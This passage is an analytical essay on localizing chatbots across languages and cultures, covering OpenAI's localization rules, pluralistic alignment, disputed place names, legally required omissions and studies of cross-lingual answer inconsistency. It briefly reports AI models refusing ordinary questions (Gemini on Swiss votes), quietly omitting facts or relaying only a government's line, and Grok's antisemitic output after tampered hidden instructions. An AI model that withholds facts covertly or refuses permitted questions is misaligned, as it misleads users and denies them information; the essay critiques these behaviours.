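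In *Descriptive relativism* (1998), the philosopher David Wong, who defends a form of relativism, describes the relativist's reply that different circumstances may explain some disagreements but can't explain many others, such as those over eating animals or the moral status of a fetus. This seems right, but it causes less trouble for a chatbot than for a philosopher, because a model can explain the main positions on abortion in every language without choosing one. But it has to choose when someone asks for something that others consider deeply wrong, such as a joke about Muhammad. To justify answering that request differently in different languages, a developer may need relativism, or at least a strong argument from self-government.

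The claim about circumstances could be stretched until it permits anything. A model that followed the single principle "respect local values" could endorse male guardianship over women in one country and condemn it in another. To prevent this, a developer can ask why a local fact matters. Poles hear an imperative as friendly, which matters because politeness depends on how people hear things. Majority support for guardianship in a country, however, doesn't make the arguments for it any better.

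### Experiments with culturally aware moderation

Chan, Redondo García and colleagues (2023), researchers at Spotify and two universities, tried to give moderation software some of this local knowledge. In *Harmonizing Global Voices*, they trained a separate version of BERT, an early language model, for each of ten places. They trained each version first to summarize local news articles, then to produce the kind of explanation that moderators had written for their decisions about podcast excerpts, and finally to predict whether an excerpt broke the rules.

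The researchers tested all the versions on podcasts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They scored each version by the chance that it would rate a real violation above an acceptable excerpt, so guessing would score 0.5. On American podcasts, the American version scored highest (0.948), and on British podcasts, the British version did (0.880). On Australian podcasts, the British version (0.925) and the Australian one (0.918) were too close to tell apart. On Canadian podcasts, the American version (0.891) clearly beat the Canadian one (0.839).

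Every version also did better than a model with no news training, wherever its news came from. Training on Indian news, for example, helped with British podcasts. So some of the improvement probably came from training on more recent text of any kind, as the researchers acknowledge.

They also asked local moderators to rank explanations written by four of the versions. In three of the four countries, moderators most often ranked their own country's version first, but each country had only two or three moderators, and their agreement could have been due to chance.

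One excerpt came from an Australian podcast attacking the Voice, a proposed body to represent Indigenous people. The Australian version gave it a 45% chance of breaking the rules, and the American version 13%. Chan and colleagues treat the higher figure as more appropriate. But a local moderator had already decided that the excerpt broke no rule and was only worth monitoring, so it isn't obvious that the Australian version did better.

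The moderators in this experiment applied one global policy. The results are therefore modest evidence that local reading helps software apply a shared rule, at least in four English-speaking countries with a lot in common, but not evidence that the countries should have different rules.

FanarGuard, the filter that Fatehkia and colleagues built at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, comes closer to applying different rules. It gives each answer one score for safety and another for agreement with norms widely recognized in Arab societies. To test it, the researchers collected 1,008 prompts, most from conversations in which users of an Arabic chatbot had complained that an answer was culturally inappropriate. Three annotators rated 1,448 answers from one to five. Between 30% and 37% of the answers from general-purpose models scored below three, compared with about 20% for two models built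 for Arabic speakers. Scores from the filter's best version differed from the annotators' average ratings about as much as the annotators' ratings differed from each other.

Some of those low scores may reflect ignorance or rudeness, which any developer should want to fix. But the rubric for the filter's training data also gives the lowest score to answers that promote views in conflict with core cultural or religious values, and only a three to an answer that balances conflicting values "without clear deference to regional norms". The topics include male guardianship, apostasy and homosexuality, so a fair account of the debate about guardianship laws could lose points for not deferring to regional norms. Fatehkia and colleagues also write that agreement with values takes precedence over factual accuracy in conversation. A developer can't justify that priority by pointing to different circumstances,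 and it conflicts directly with the argument from truth.

Both projects treat a country or region as having one culture. But in *Seeing Hate Differently*, Cai and Zafarani (2025) found that Singaporeans agreed with each other less often than with Americans in a set of hate-speech ratings by 1,064 people from five countries. Telling an older Llama model about a rater's background didn't help it predict that person's ratings (accuracy went from 57.2% to 56.8%), but showing it the person's earlier ratings raised accuracy to 61.5%. Cai and Zafarani's own method, which uses combinations of traits such as religion and nationality, beat the best alternative by only about 1%, and they aren't sure it captures culture at all.

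### Dissenters, minorities and governments

If Singaporeans disagree this much about hate speech, somebody has to decide whose views a Singaporean norm represents. Usually it will represent the majority or the people with the most power, and it can silence everyone else. In 2020, critics accused TikTok of suppressing LGBTQ content in countries including Turkey, where homosexuality is legal but widely stigmatized. Chan and colleagues suggest that the company may have thought it was adapting to local culture, but gay people in Turkey belong to that culture too.

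In *Human Rights and Asian Values*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) gives good reasons to doubt the claim, sometimes made by defenders of local norms, that dissent on such matters is a Western import. Governments that appeal to "Asian values" often cite Confucius as an authority on obedience, but Sen notes that when Confucius was asked how to serve a prince, he replied, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." The Indian emperor Ashoka had public inscriptions carved in favor of religious tolerance more than two thousand years ago. A model that presented only the parts of these traditions that favor obedience would describe them badly.

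A better reply is that universal standards also fail minorities. Hershcovich and colleagues cite a study of a large English training dataset, where a filter for slurs and obscene words disproportionately removed text by and about African Americans and LGBTQ people. Local norms can also come from minorities themselves. For *Mod-Guide* (2026), members of religious and ethnic minorities in Bangladesh labeled and explained examples of insensitive speech in Bengali. A general list of slurs would probably miss many of these examples, so minorities may benefit from more local norms on insults.

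This reply works less well when the majority takes offense at what the minority wants to say or know. If a teenager in Konya asks a chatbot how to tell her parents that she is gay, following the majority's norm could mean refusing to help her. Asking minorities what insults them wouldn't solve this problem, because her question doesn't involve an insult. A defender of local norms can let the majority's views affect the tone of the answer, and perhaps prompt practical advice about her safety, but has little reason to let them decide whether she gets an answer.

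Governments can misuse local norms by claiming to speak for the whole community. At a United Nations conference on human rights in 1993, several Asian delegations stressed cultural differences from the West, and Sen quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who said that "individuals must put the state's rights before their own". A developer who accepted this statement as a Chinese norm would be relying on officials whom the norm protects.

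A community is distinct from its government, and a developer can look for the community's norms in its literature, religious life and open arguments. This approach is reasonable in Japan or Chile but much harder where the law punishes criticism, because silence there doesn't show that people agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about moral codes that people accept while a few members of society hold great power over the rest. Accepting such a code may have been prudent, but that doesn't give the code moral authority. Likewise, the lack of public criticism of the Saudi king doesn't show that Saudis want chatbots to avoid criticizing him.

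A relativist might still say that outsiders shouldn't interfere. Wong once argued, roughly, that we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. If a society restricts its press for the good of the community, and its values really do support this, we might be unable to justify interfering, because our reasons would depend on values its members don't share. But a chatbot that answers a question isn't obviously interfering with anyone, since the person who asked wanted the answer. If refusing counts as interference, Wong's principle requires a justification the person could accept, and a Thai citizen who wants to criticize the king may well reject the values behind the refusal.

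## A fixed minimum with local variation above it

A Thai royalist and a Thai republican disagree about whether a chatbot should help anyone mock the king, but they would probably agree that it shouldn't help anyone murder a protester. A fixed minimum with local variation above it is a compromise built on agreements like this one. Few people would reject this compromise outright, so most of the argument is about what the minimum contains and who may make exceptions to it.

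### Thick and thin morality

The philosopher Michael Walzer gave the idea its best-known form in *Thick and Thin* (1994). He begins with news pictures of people marching through Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer understood at once that they wanted their leaders to stop lying, the police to stop arresting people arbitrarily, and the law to apply to party officials too. People from very different cultures could have joined the march without first agreeing on a theory of justice.

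Walzer calls this shared part thin morality. Thick morality is a particular society's much more detailed ideas about how to live. He expected the Czechs to go home and argue about issues such as health care and schools, and to settle them in light of their own history without asking foreigners to agree.

Walzer thinks people learn a thick morality first and discover the thin part they share with others on special occasions, such as the fall of a tyranny, so the thin part is not a foundation on which each culture builds. If he is right, a developer has to look for rules that people with different moralities already accept, often for different reasons. It can't work out the minimum from first principles and leave each country to fill in the details.

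The usual objection is that thin morality is too general to decide hard cases. People can appeal to "truth" to condemn a government that lies about its prisoners, but not to decide whether a model's answer about Ceuta should begin with Spain's position or Morocco's. In an argument over a joke about Muhammad, one side can appeal to freedom and the other to protection from humiliation, and both values arguably belong in the minimum. To choose between them, people have to define freedom and humiliation in more detail, and they disagree again because they draw on their thick moralities to do so.

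This objection seems right about hard cases, but many cases are easy. People don't need a theory of justice to see that a chatbot shouldn't repeat more false claims in Mandarin than in English. Still, the objection means that a developer needs more rules than Walzer's thin morality can supply, especially about balance and omission, and can't present those extra rules as ones everyone already accepts. A proposed common neutrality standard for Wikipedia's language editions has the same problem.

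### OpenAI's version

OpenAI has written the most detailed version of the compromise, in its *Model Spec* and in a February 2026 statement on localization. It revised the *Model Spec* in December 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries of those revisions in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to localization, so the rules in the October 2025 edition probably still apply.

OpenAI's minimum has two parts. It applies what it calls red-line principles everywhere, including in versions it builds with governments. It makes its other promises only for products it offers directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT.

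| OpenAI's promise | Products covered |
|---|---|
| No help with severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance | All |
| No use for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life | All |
| Privacy in people's interactions with AI | All |
| Easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information | OpenAI's own consumer products |
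| Localization may change language or tone, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented" | OpenAI's own consumer products |
| A notice in each reply that omits or adds something because of local law | OpenAI's own consumer products |

OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models, and administrators of ChatGPT subscriptions for organizations, to keep the last three promises, but it doesn't require them to. It reasons that the promises may not make sense in every case and that people can always use the consumer product instead.

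The *Model Spec* explains how the rule about tone and substance should work inside a model. Each instruction has a level of authority. Nobody can override a rule at the top, or root, level. A user-level rule is a default that applies unless someone explicitly asks for something else. A guideline is weaker because context alone can override it, as when a user asks for a realistic pirate and the model starts swearing. In OpenAI's consumer products, localization may override guidelines but nothing above them, except to comply with the law.

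The rules on objectivity and honesty are both at the user level. The honesty rule forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding. So asking in Arabic can by itself make an answer more formal, but it shouldn't change which facts about Ceuta the answer contains. A student who wants the best case for Morocco's claim can ask for it, in any language. OpenAI says defaults like these shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes", but in many models they seem to do so when the language changes.

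The rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, so the ban on overriding higher rules doesn't protect it from localization. Yet the *Model Spec* treats refusing to discuss a polarizing event as an implicit endorsement of the status quo. In its example, a question about Tiananmen Square, a good answer describes the 1989 massacre and China's censorship of it, while one of the bad answers describes the square's monuments and celebrations. A localized ChatGPT that gave that bad answer would still break the honesty rule, but one that openly declined to discuss 1989 might not break any rule above a guideline.

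The *Model Spec* also has a small moral minimum, under which the model should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Walzer would probably call this minimum thin morality. On a question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should normally explain the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. Most questions that divide communities, such as male guardianship or blasphemy, fall somewhere between slavery and euthanasia, and a developer has to decide which they resemble more.

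### A student app and a government chatbot

OpenAI's first public example of localization is fairly uncontroversial. In September 2025, Estonia began AI Leap, a three-year school program that includes a student app developed with OpenAI. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to make the app prompt students with questions, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* describes a student who asks about the chemical properties of metals and doesn't get a direct answer. The program also needs local safety advice, because Estonia's emergency number is 112, not 911. Apolitical's *AI Leap* adds that the app can recognize warning signs in a conversation and direct a student to Estonian support services.

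Even here, the app's rule of answering only in Estonian, except in language lessons, is a political choice. It suits a country of about 1.3 million people that worries about the future of its language, but a student in Narva, where most people speak Russian, may see it differently.

A better test of OpenAI's rule would be a question about 1940, when the Soviet Union annexed Estonia. Estonia calls this an illegal occupation, and Russian officials have said Estonia joined lawfully. Under the rule, the student app should present the same facts with the same balance as ordinary ChatGPT does for a Russian speaker in Berlin. But the pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to institutions, and the *Model Spec* only encourages administrators of such subscriptions to follow the rule. OpenAI's promise about tone and substance may therefore not formally bind the one pilot its localization statement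 describes.

Some Estonians worry that the app will not be local enough. AI Leap commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to assess the program's risks. The assessment, completed in June 2026, lists twelve. One is that the app will not be grounded enough in Estonia's curriculum and culture. Another, which the assessment calls value drift, is that an app controlled by a foreign company will convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. These are scenarios, not observed effects.

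The planned ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates raises the opposite worry. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reports that OpenAI is designing it for the Emirati government's use. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hopes its answers will be consistent with the monarchy's political line. Because this version isn't a consumer product, only the red lines would clearly apply.

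Suppose a civil servant in Abu Dhabi asks it about the war in Yemen and gets only her government's account. That crosses a red line if it counts as large-scale manipulation, but OpenAI's text leaves this unclear. The objection to Walzer applies here too, because almost everyone can accept a ban on manipulation until they have to define it. OpenAI could reply that she can use the ordinary ChatGPT, which Albergotti says will remain available in the Emirates. That is a reasonable answer if her employer allows both versions and she knows they may give different accounts.

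### What other developers say

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a short list of hard constraints that no instruction can override, such as never helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude should be even-handed on political questions by default, but a business that deploys it may change this. Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, regardless of the business's instructions, even if it doesn't explain why. The notice OpenAI promises would be more informative because it would give a reason. But Anthropic's rule also covers products built by other companies, where many people will use a localized model.

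Google's published approach to its Gemini app says the model should follow the user's directions and not express a particular opinion unless told to. Google has been more specific about local variation in its maps. After President Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico in 2025, Google announced that Maps users in the United States would see "Gulf of America", users in Mexico would see "Gulf of Mexico", and everyone else would see both. The name depends on the user's country, so a Spanish speaker in Texas sees "Gulf of America".

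Publicly funded models can apply one country's norms in other countries. Switzerland's public universities released Apertus in 2025, a model trained on text in more than a thousand languages. Its developers wrote a charter for controversial topics based on Swiss constitutional values, including neutrality and consensus-building. Many people elsewhere might be happy with those values, but a Kenyan who uses Apertus in Swahili still gets a model designed to handle disagreement according to Swiss values.

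A government can also write the minimum. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". This is a fixed minimum too, but it requires some of the omissions that OpenAI's minimum is supposed to prevent, so a minimum offers protection only if its contents are good.

### Showing everyone the range of views

A developer could avoid much of this by giving every user the same overview of people's opinions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model might reflect disagreement among people.

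A model with Overton pluralism presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that are politically acceptable at a given time.) Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Such a model would explain both Spain's and Morocco's positions on who should own Ceuta, whatever language the question was asked in.

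With steerable pluralism, the model can answer from a particular perspective, such as that of a Moroccan nationalist. If the user chooses the perspective, she knows the answer reflects it. If a developer chooses it for everyone who writes in Arabic, users may mistake the same answer for a complete account.

A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as people in some population do. If 80% of Spaniards would give one answer and 20% another, the model gives the first in 80% of its replies. A researcher could use such a model to simulate an opinion poll. It would be a strange way to answer one person's question, because one time in five that person would get the minority view without knowing it. The model would also repeat popular mistakes. Sorensen and colleagues report that training to align models with human preferences may make them worse at matching a population's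 spread of answers, so a developer who wanted distributional pluralism would probably have to train for it specifically.

Overton pluralism seems the best default for contested opinions, because the model doesn't have to guess who is asking. But someone still has to decide which views are reasonable. The view that leaving Islam should be a crime has significant support in some countries and almost none in others, so the range of views depends on which countries the developer counts. If the developer counts the whole world, nearly everyone will find at least one of the included views outrageous.

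Some requests, such as one for a rude limerick, also leave no room for a range of views. A person who wants to know whether frog meat is safe may not want to read about disagreements among schools of Islamic law before getting an answer. For questions of opinion, a developer could make it part of the minimum that every version of an answer includes the main views, and let their order and explanation vary.

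### Falklands or Malvinas

A disputed place name is a good test of OpenAI's rule because it can seem to be only a matter of language but still imply a claim. Britain governs the islands that English speakers call the Falklands and Spanish speakers call the Malvinas, but Argentina claims them, and the two countries fought a war over them in 1982.

A model that says "Malvinas" in Spanish has changed only the language, because "Malvinas" is the Spanish name for the Falkland Islands. Even a Spaniard who thinks the islands are rightly British will use it. The name comes from a French one that refers to sailors from Saint-Malo. The United Nations writes "Falkland Islands (Malvinas)" in English and reverses the order in Spanish.

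The capital, Stanley in English, is different because Argentina's military government renamed it Puerto Argentino while its troops occupied the islands in 1982. A Spanish speaker who rejects Argentina's claim has little reason to use that name, or to call the Argentine landing a "recovery", as is common in Argentina, since that word implies the islands already belonged to Argentina.

This suggests a rough test of whether someone who rejects the claim would still use the word when speaking that language. "Sebta" passes because an Arabic speaker who thinks Ceuta is Spanish will still call it Sebta. "Taiwan, Province of China" fails because someone who rejects China's claim to Taiwan would not use it. The test is less useful for Derry and Londonderry, since both names are used in English and either can suggest a side. There, a model can give both names at first mention or use the one the user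 chose.

Names are easier to handle than emphasis. Imagine two answers about the islands built from the same facts. Britain has governed them since 1833, apart from the Argentine occupation in 1982. Argentina says Britain took them by force and that today's islanders descend from a population Britain planted there. In 2013 the islanders voted by 1,513 to 3 to remain a British territory. The UN General Assembly has called on both governments to negotiate. The Spanish answer has four sentences on 1833 and half a sentence on the vote, and the English answer does the reverse. Both are accurate and complete, but readers of the Spanish answer would probably think Argentina had the better case, while readers of the English one would probably favor Britain.

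Many versions of the compromise would let an Arabic answer about Ceuta spend longer on colonial history. OpenAI's rule forbids this because it protects the balance of facts as well as their substance. The stricter rule seems better for deciding how much space each side gets, but perhaps not for deciding the order of claims or how much background to include. An Argentine reader doesn't need to be told that there was a war over the Falklands, and starting with the claim she already knows does little harm if the other one is presented fairly. To check whether answers in two languages differ in more than tone, a developer could translate both into a third language and see whether readers can tell which country the writer supports.

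So tone and substance can often be separated, but only by someone who knows both languages well and reads whole answers. Checking answers against a list of approved names would flag "Puerto Argentino" but not the four sentences on 1833.

### Who may authorize an omission

The exception for legal compliance could undo much of this. OpenAI did not define "legal requirements" in its February statement, so the term could cover a statute, a court order, a regulator's letter or a minister's phone call. A developer could keep the exception narrow by accepting only a published law or a court order, and by leaving out only what that law or order requires. Governments are held to roughly the same standard under the legality and necessity tests of Article 19.

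Albergotti imagines a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might get a message saying the request violates local law. But asking a question isn't promotion, and neither is a factual answer about which countries allow same-sex marriage. A company that blocked both would be enforcing a broader law than the one the country passed. The message would also be worse than the notice OpenAI has promised, which is supposed to explain what the model left out and why. Telling a frightened teenager that her question was illegal might stop her from asking anyone else.

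A law applies in a territory, so it cannot justify removing content for everyone who uses a language. If Emirati law forbids a sentence, a developer may have a reason to remove it for users in Dubai, but not for Arabic speakers in Tunis or Detroit. The developer could apply the restriction outside the model, based on the user's location, instead of training it into a shared model.

Even a clear law may lack the moral authority to justify an omission. Germany bans Holocaust denial, and the argument from self-government supports respecting that ban because Germans can publicly criticize it and vote for parties that would repeal it. The same argument gives little support to a law against criticizing a king, because such a law prevents the public debate through which people might decide to change it. A company may still have practical reasons to obey, since the government could block its service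 or arrest its staff. Those reasons can explain the omission, but they don't make the law a community norm.

### Whether a notice is enough

OpenAI promises to state in each affected reply what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the information, and to identify anything it added for legal reasons. The Oversight Board has called for similar notices. These notices would fix one serious wrong, which is deceiving the reader. A reader who knows that Thai law shaped an answer about the monarchy is no longer deceived and can look elsewhere.

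Google tried this in China, where in 2006 it opened a censored search engine and told users when it had removed results to comply with local law. It argued that a limited service with a notice was better for Chinese users than no service. Critics replied that Google was legitimizing censorship. Both sides had a point, because the notices told users that results were missing but didn't let them see those results. In 2010, after a cyberattack that it traced to China, Google stopped censoring its results and sent users to its Hong Kong site.

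Knowing that something has been left out can matter a lot to users. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that Chinese censorship works best when people don't notice it, and that people who do notice often become more curious about what the government is hiding. If this applies to chatbots, notices could make censorship less effective, which would give governments a reason to forbid them. OpenAI's promise has no exception for a secret order, so if it received one, the company would have to refuse to omit the content, withdraw the product or break its promise.

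A notice helps least when the person has no other way to find the information. An exile in London can search for the missing facts in a minute, while someone in a country that blocks most foreign websites may learn only that she isn't allowed to know them. The omission is still just as unjust, although the company has at least been honest about it. Some information is also too important to replace with a notice. OpenAI promises easy access to safety-critical information but doesn't say what happens if a law forbids it, for instance by banning advice on where a gay man can safely get an HIV test. If the minimum is really fixed, the model should give that advice even where the law forbids it.

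Outsiders would also have trouble checking whether the notices appear when they should, since a reply with a hidden omission looks like any other reply. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that companies' existing safety documents can miss important ways a model comes to break its published rules. In July 2025, for example, an unauthorized change to the hidden instructions of xAI's Grok led it to make frequent antisemitic comments, and the risk framework that xAI published the next month described no measures against such changes. Those comments were easy to see because they were public, but few people would notice if one paragraph disappeared from answers in one country. To detect such an omission, an auditor would need to ask the same questions from several countries, in several languages, and compare the replies with the notices attached to them.

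## Does language show which community a user belongs to?

A developer who wants a model to follow community norms has to know which community each user belongs to. The language of the question is the easiest clue to use because the model always has it. But if language often indicates the wrong community, a model that relies on it will often apply norms that aren't the user's own, which the argument for community norms doesn't justify.

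### Most Spanish speakers aren't Mexican

The Instituto Cervantes, the public body that promotes Spanish, counts about 519 million native speakers in its yearly report *Spanish* (2025). Mexicans are the largest national group, at 130 million. If a model applied Mexican norms to everyone who wrote in Spanish, 389 million native speakers, or 75%, would get another country's norms.

Spain's norms would be a worse choice than Mexico's, since they would be foreign to 91% of native Spanish speakers rather than 75%. Many Spanish speakers in the United States come from Mexican families and may well share Mexican norms. But even if all 45.5 million of them counted as Mexican, Mexico's norms would still be foreign to about two-thirds of native speakers. Counting learners and people with limited Spanish raises the share for Mexico's norms from 75% to 78%.

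This matters because Spanish-speaking countries are far apart on some subjects. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, at least half of adults in Mexico and Argentina called abortion morally unacceptable (Evans, Lesage et al., 2026, *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*). In Spain only 40% of Christians did, and the share among all adults is almost certainly lower. Spanish-speaking countries can also differ on non-moral questions, such as which guidelines their doctors follow.

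Japanese is a much better clue to a user's community. About 120.65 million Japanese nationals lived in Japan at the start of 2025, according to Dawn's *Japanese population sees record drop in 2024* (2025). That October, 1.3 million lived abroad, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *海外在留邦人数調査統計*, an annual count of Japanese nationals overseas. About 99% of Japanese nationals therefore live in Japan. These figures count citizens, not speakers, but no other country has a large Japanese-speaking population.

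Even Japanese can be a misleading guide to a user's community. Japan has 3.67 million foreign residents, nearly three times the number of Japanese abroad, and many of them use Japanese every day. If a Vietnamese care worker in Osaka asks a question in Japanese, a model can correctly infer which country's law she lives under, but it can infer little about her religion or her family's customs. Knowing that someone is Japanese doesn't identify a community with shared norms either, just as knowing that someone is from Northern Ireland doesn't settle whether to say Derry or Londonderry.

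A model could better identify a Spanish speaker's community by noticing dialect. Someone who writes "vos tenés" for "you have" is more likely to be from Argentina or Central America than from Spain. But dialect shows where a person learned the language, which may not be where she lives now. About one in ten native Spanish speakers lives in a country where Spanish isn't the main language, and the United States has nearly as many native speakers as Spain. A woman who left El Salvador for Los Angeles thirty years ago may still write like a Salvadoran but disagree with her cousins in San Salvador on many issues.

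Multilingual users are even harder to place. About 1.9 million people in Morocco know at least some Spanish. If a shopkeeper in Tetouan asks about nearby Ceuta in Spanish, a model that sets its norms by language will give him the answer meant for Spaniards. Learners can also outnumber native speakers, as in China, which has about 66,000 learners of Spanish and 18,500 native speakers, according to *El español supera los 640 millones de usuarios potenciales* (Monreal, 2026). A question in Spanish from Beijing may well come from a Chinese student.

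Sometimes the language in a prompt comes from a document the user has pasted in, not from the user. A lawyer in Madrid might paste in a Moroccan court ruling on child custody and ask for a Spanish summary. If the model took the Arabic text as a clue to her values, it might leave out something her client needs to know.

### One electorate, four languages

Spanish speakers live under some twenty governments, so a defender of local norms could justify some differences between answers by pointing to real political differences. That argument is much weaker in Switzerland, where one electorate votes on the same federal proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh.

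Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked nine models about 48 proposals that Swiss voters decided in national votes between March 2021 and March 2026, including a ban on face coverings, a climate law and an electronic ID. The Swiss government publishes a booklet about each proposal in all four national languages. Barmettler gave each model the booklet's short summary in one language at a time and told it to answer only yes or no. The settings minimized random variation, so chance should explain little of the result.

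One of the nine, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused nearly every question in German, so the main comparison covers the other eight.

| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
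| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

A model that flipped a coin for each answer would give the same answer in all four languages on one vote in eight. A model that always said no would be 100% consistent, which helps explain why Grok looks fairly consistent. Differences between languages were statistically significant only for Llama and Mistral.

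The most striking number in the table, Mistral's 82% in Romansh, calls for some caution because Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, leaving only about 28 answers. If every refusal had been a no, the figure would fall to about 48%, still well above Mistral's 17% in German. The refusals don't make Mistral's consistency score unfairly low, because Barmettler left them out when checking whether answers agreed, and an extra answer can break an agreement but can't create one.

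French- and German-speaking Swiss often vote differently, especially on European integration, welfare and the army, a divide known as the Röstigraben. But the gaps between the models' French and German answers didn't follow the gaps between French- and German-speaking cantons. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.23) and could easily be due to chance. With only 48 votes, the test had roughly even odds of missing a modest link, so it can't rule one out.

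Llama's answers in Italian are stronger evidence. Barmettler classified 23 of the proposals as progressive and 17 as conservative, and Llama approved 94% of all the proposals when asked in Italian. A community with political convictions would support some and oppose others, so Llama's answers don't plausibly represent the politics of Italian-speaking Switzerland or any other place.

Even if the models had reproduced the Röstigraben perfectly, it would be hard to defend giving a voter in Lausanne different advice from a voter in Zurich. They are voting on the same text, and both will live under it if it passes. The model could tell the Lausanne voter that French-speaking cantons usually favor such proposals and let her decide how much that matters. If it recommends a yes because she wrote in French, it assumes she shares her neighbors' opinions. A bilingual voter in Biel, where French and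 German are both official, could get opposite recommendations by asking in each language.

The study probably exaggerates how much ordinary conversations would differ between languages. A small change in wording can switch a nearly undecided model from yes to no, while a chatbot that explained both sides might give nearly the same explanation in each language. The titles of the votes also stayed in German, which may have affected the answers in the other three languages. GPT-5.4's answers in German matched the real result 97.9% of the time, so it may have memorized some of the outcomes, which would help it to be consistent. Still, the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude suggest that a model can serve several languages without answering very differently in each.

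### When language overrides a stated nationality

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) argues that the language a user writes in can override what users say about themselves. It defines cross-lingual cultural inconsistency as a model giving the same user answers with different meanings when she asks the same question in different languages. In the paper's example, a British user asks a question about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish.

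Resck and colleagues call this a failure to follow instructions. If the user has said she is British, that is better evidence about her culture than the language she is using. But they think adapting to the language is often appropriate when a user hasn't given any background.

They tested three fairly small models with multiple-choice questions about everyday life, in English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian. Their measure of agreement between languages is 0 when the answers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Unusable answers count as disagreements, so a model can't improve its score by producing nonsense.

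Giving the models a nationality raised agreement surprisingly little. Averaged over eight nationalities, agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.32 for Qwen, from 0.41 to 0.42 for Llama and from 0.58 to 0.62 for Gemma. But the test differs from the situation in the definition. With the instruction "You are a person from Mexico", the model has to play a Mexican, while a user who writes "I'm from Mexico" is describing herself, and a model might treat that differently.

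To find out where the language takes effect, Resck and colleagues also examined which answer each model favored at successive stages of its calculation. In the later stages, the models increasingly favored answers typical of a country associated with the language, such as Indonesia for Indonesian. In Llama, this happened at about the same point as its answers settled. Algeria, which the study used to represent Arabic, was the only country that didn't fit the pattern in Llama. This may be because Arabic, like Spanish, is spoken in too many countries to suggest just one.

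Their remedy is a training method called C-3PO, which uses the model's own answers. Suppose a question about the most popular sport gets "soccer" in five languages, "baseball" in two and "badminton" in one. The training works as follows:

1. The researchers ask the model the question in all eight languages, without mentioning a country.
2. They take the most common answer, here soccer, as the consensus. At least two languages must have chosen it, and they discard the question if there is a tie.
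3. For each language, they pair the consensus with an answer to reject. A language that said "baseball" gets soccer paired with baseball. A language that already said "soccer" gets it paired with a wrong option picked at random.
4. They drop some questions so that languages that often disagree with the consensus don't dominate the training.
5. They train the model to make the consensus answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, working on all eight versions of a question together.

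The method made answers more consistent, but it didn't make the models better at following the nationality in the instructions.

| Model, with a nationality given | Agreement between languages, before | After | Answers that fit the nationality, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.32 | 0.41 | 42% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 58% | 56% |

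This isn't very surprising, because the training never uses a nationality. It teaches the model to give the answer it already gives in most of its languages, which may be wrong for a Mexican user. Resck and colleagues recognize that consistency and following a stated nationality are separate goals.

The training also lowered Llama's score on questions about the eight countries in the study, from 70% to 62%. A version that relied less strictly on the majority answer recovered most of both losses. Consistency also improved on questions without multiple-choice options, in 29 of 30 comparisons. The three models are much smaller than the ones behind the main chatbots, and those larger models may be better at using what people tell them.

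Resck and colleagues warn that someone could replace the consensus with a chosen target and use the same method to impose one culture's answers on every language. They recommend using the method only where the user's background is explicit, and checking before release whether the answers have come to favor particular countries. Their caution seems right, because agreement between languages on the most popular sport is worth very little if the question doesn't specify a country.

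### Other ways to find out

A Mexican woman in Chicago might ask, in Spanish, how much money to give at a friend's wedding in Seville. Her language suggests Mexico, if the model assumes she belongs to the largest national group of Spanish speakers. Her location and account settings suggest the United States, and her background, if she has mentioned it, also suggests Mexico. All four are wrong, because she needs to know the custom in Seville. The model would do best to read the question carefully or, if she hasn't mentioned Seville, to ask where the wedding is.

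Location is most useful when the answer depends on the law or on local services, such as an emergency number. It is a poor guide to values because migrants and tourists bring their values with them, and the detected location can be wrong if a user has software that hides it. Using location also raises a privacy problem that using language doesn't, because an app can estimate a person's city from her internet connection without asking her. If her location changes what the service will discuss, she may never know why she got a particular answer.

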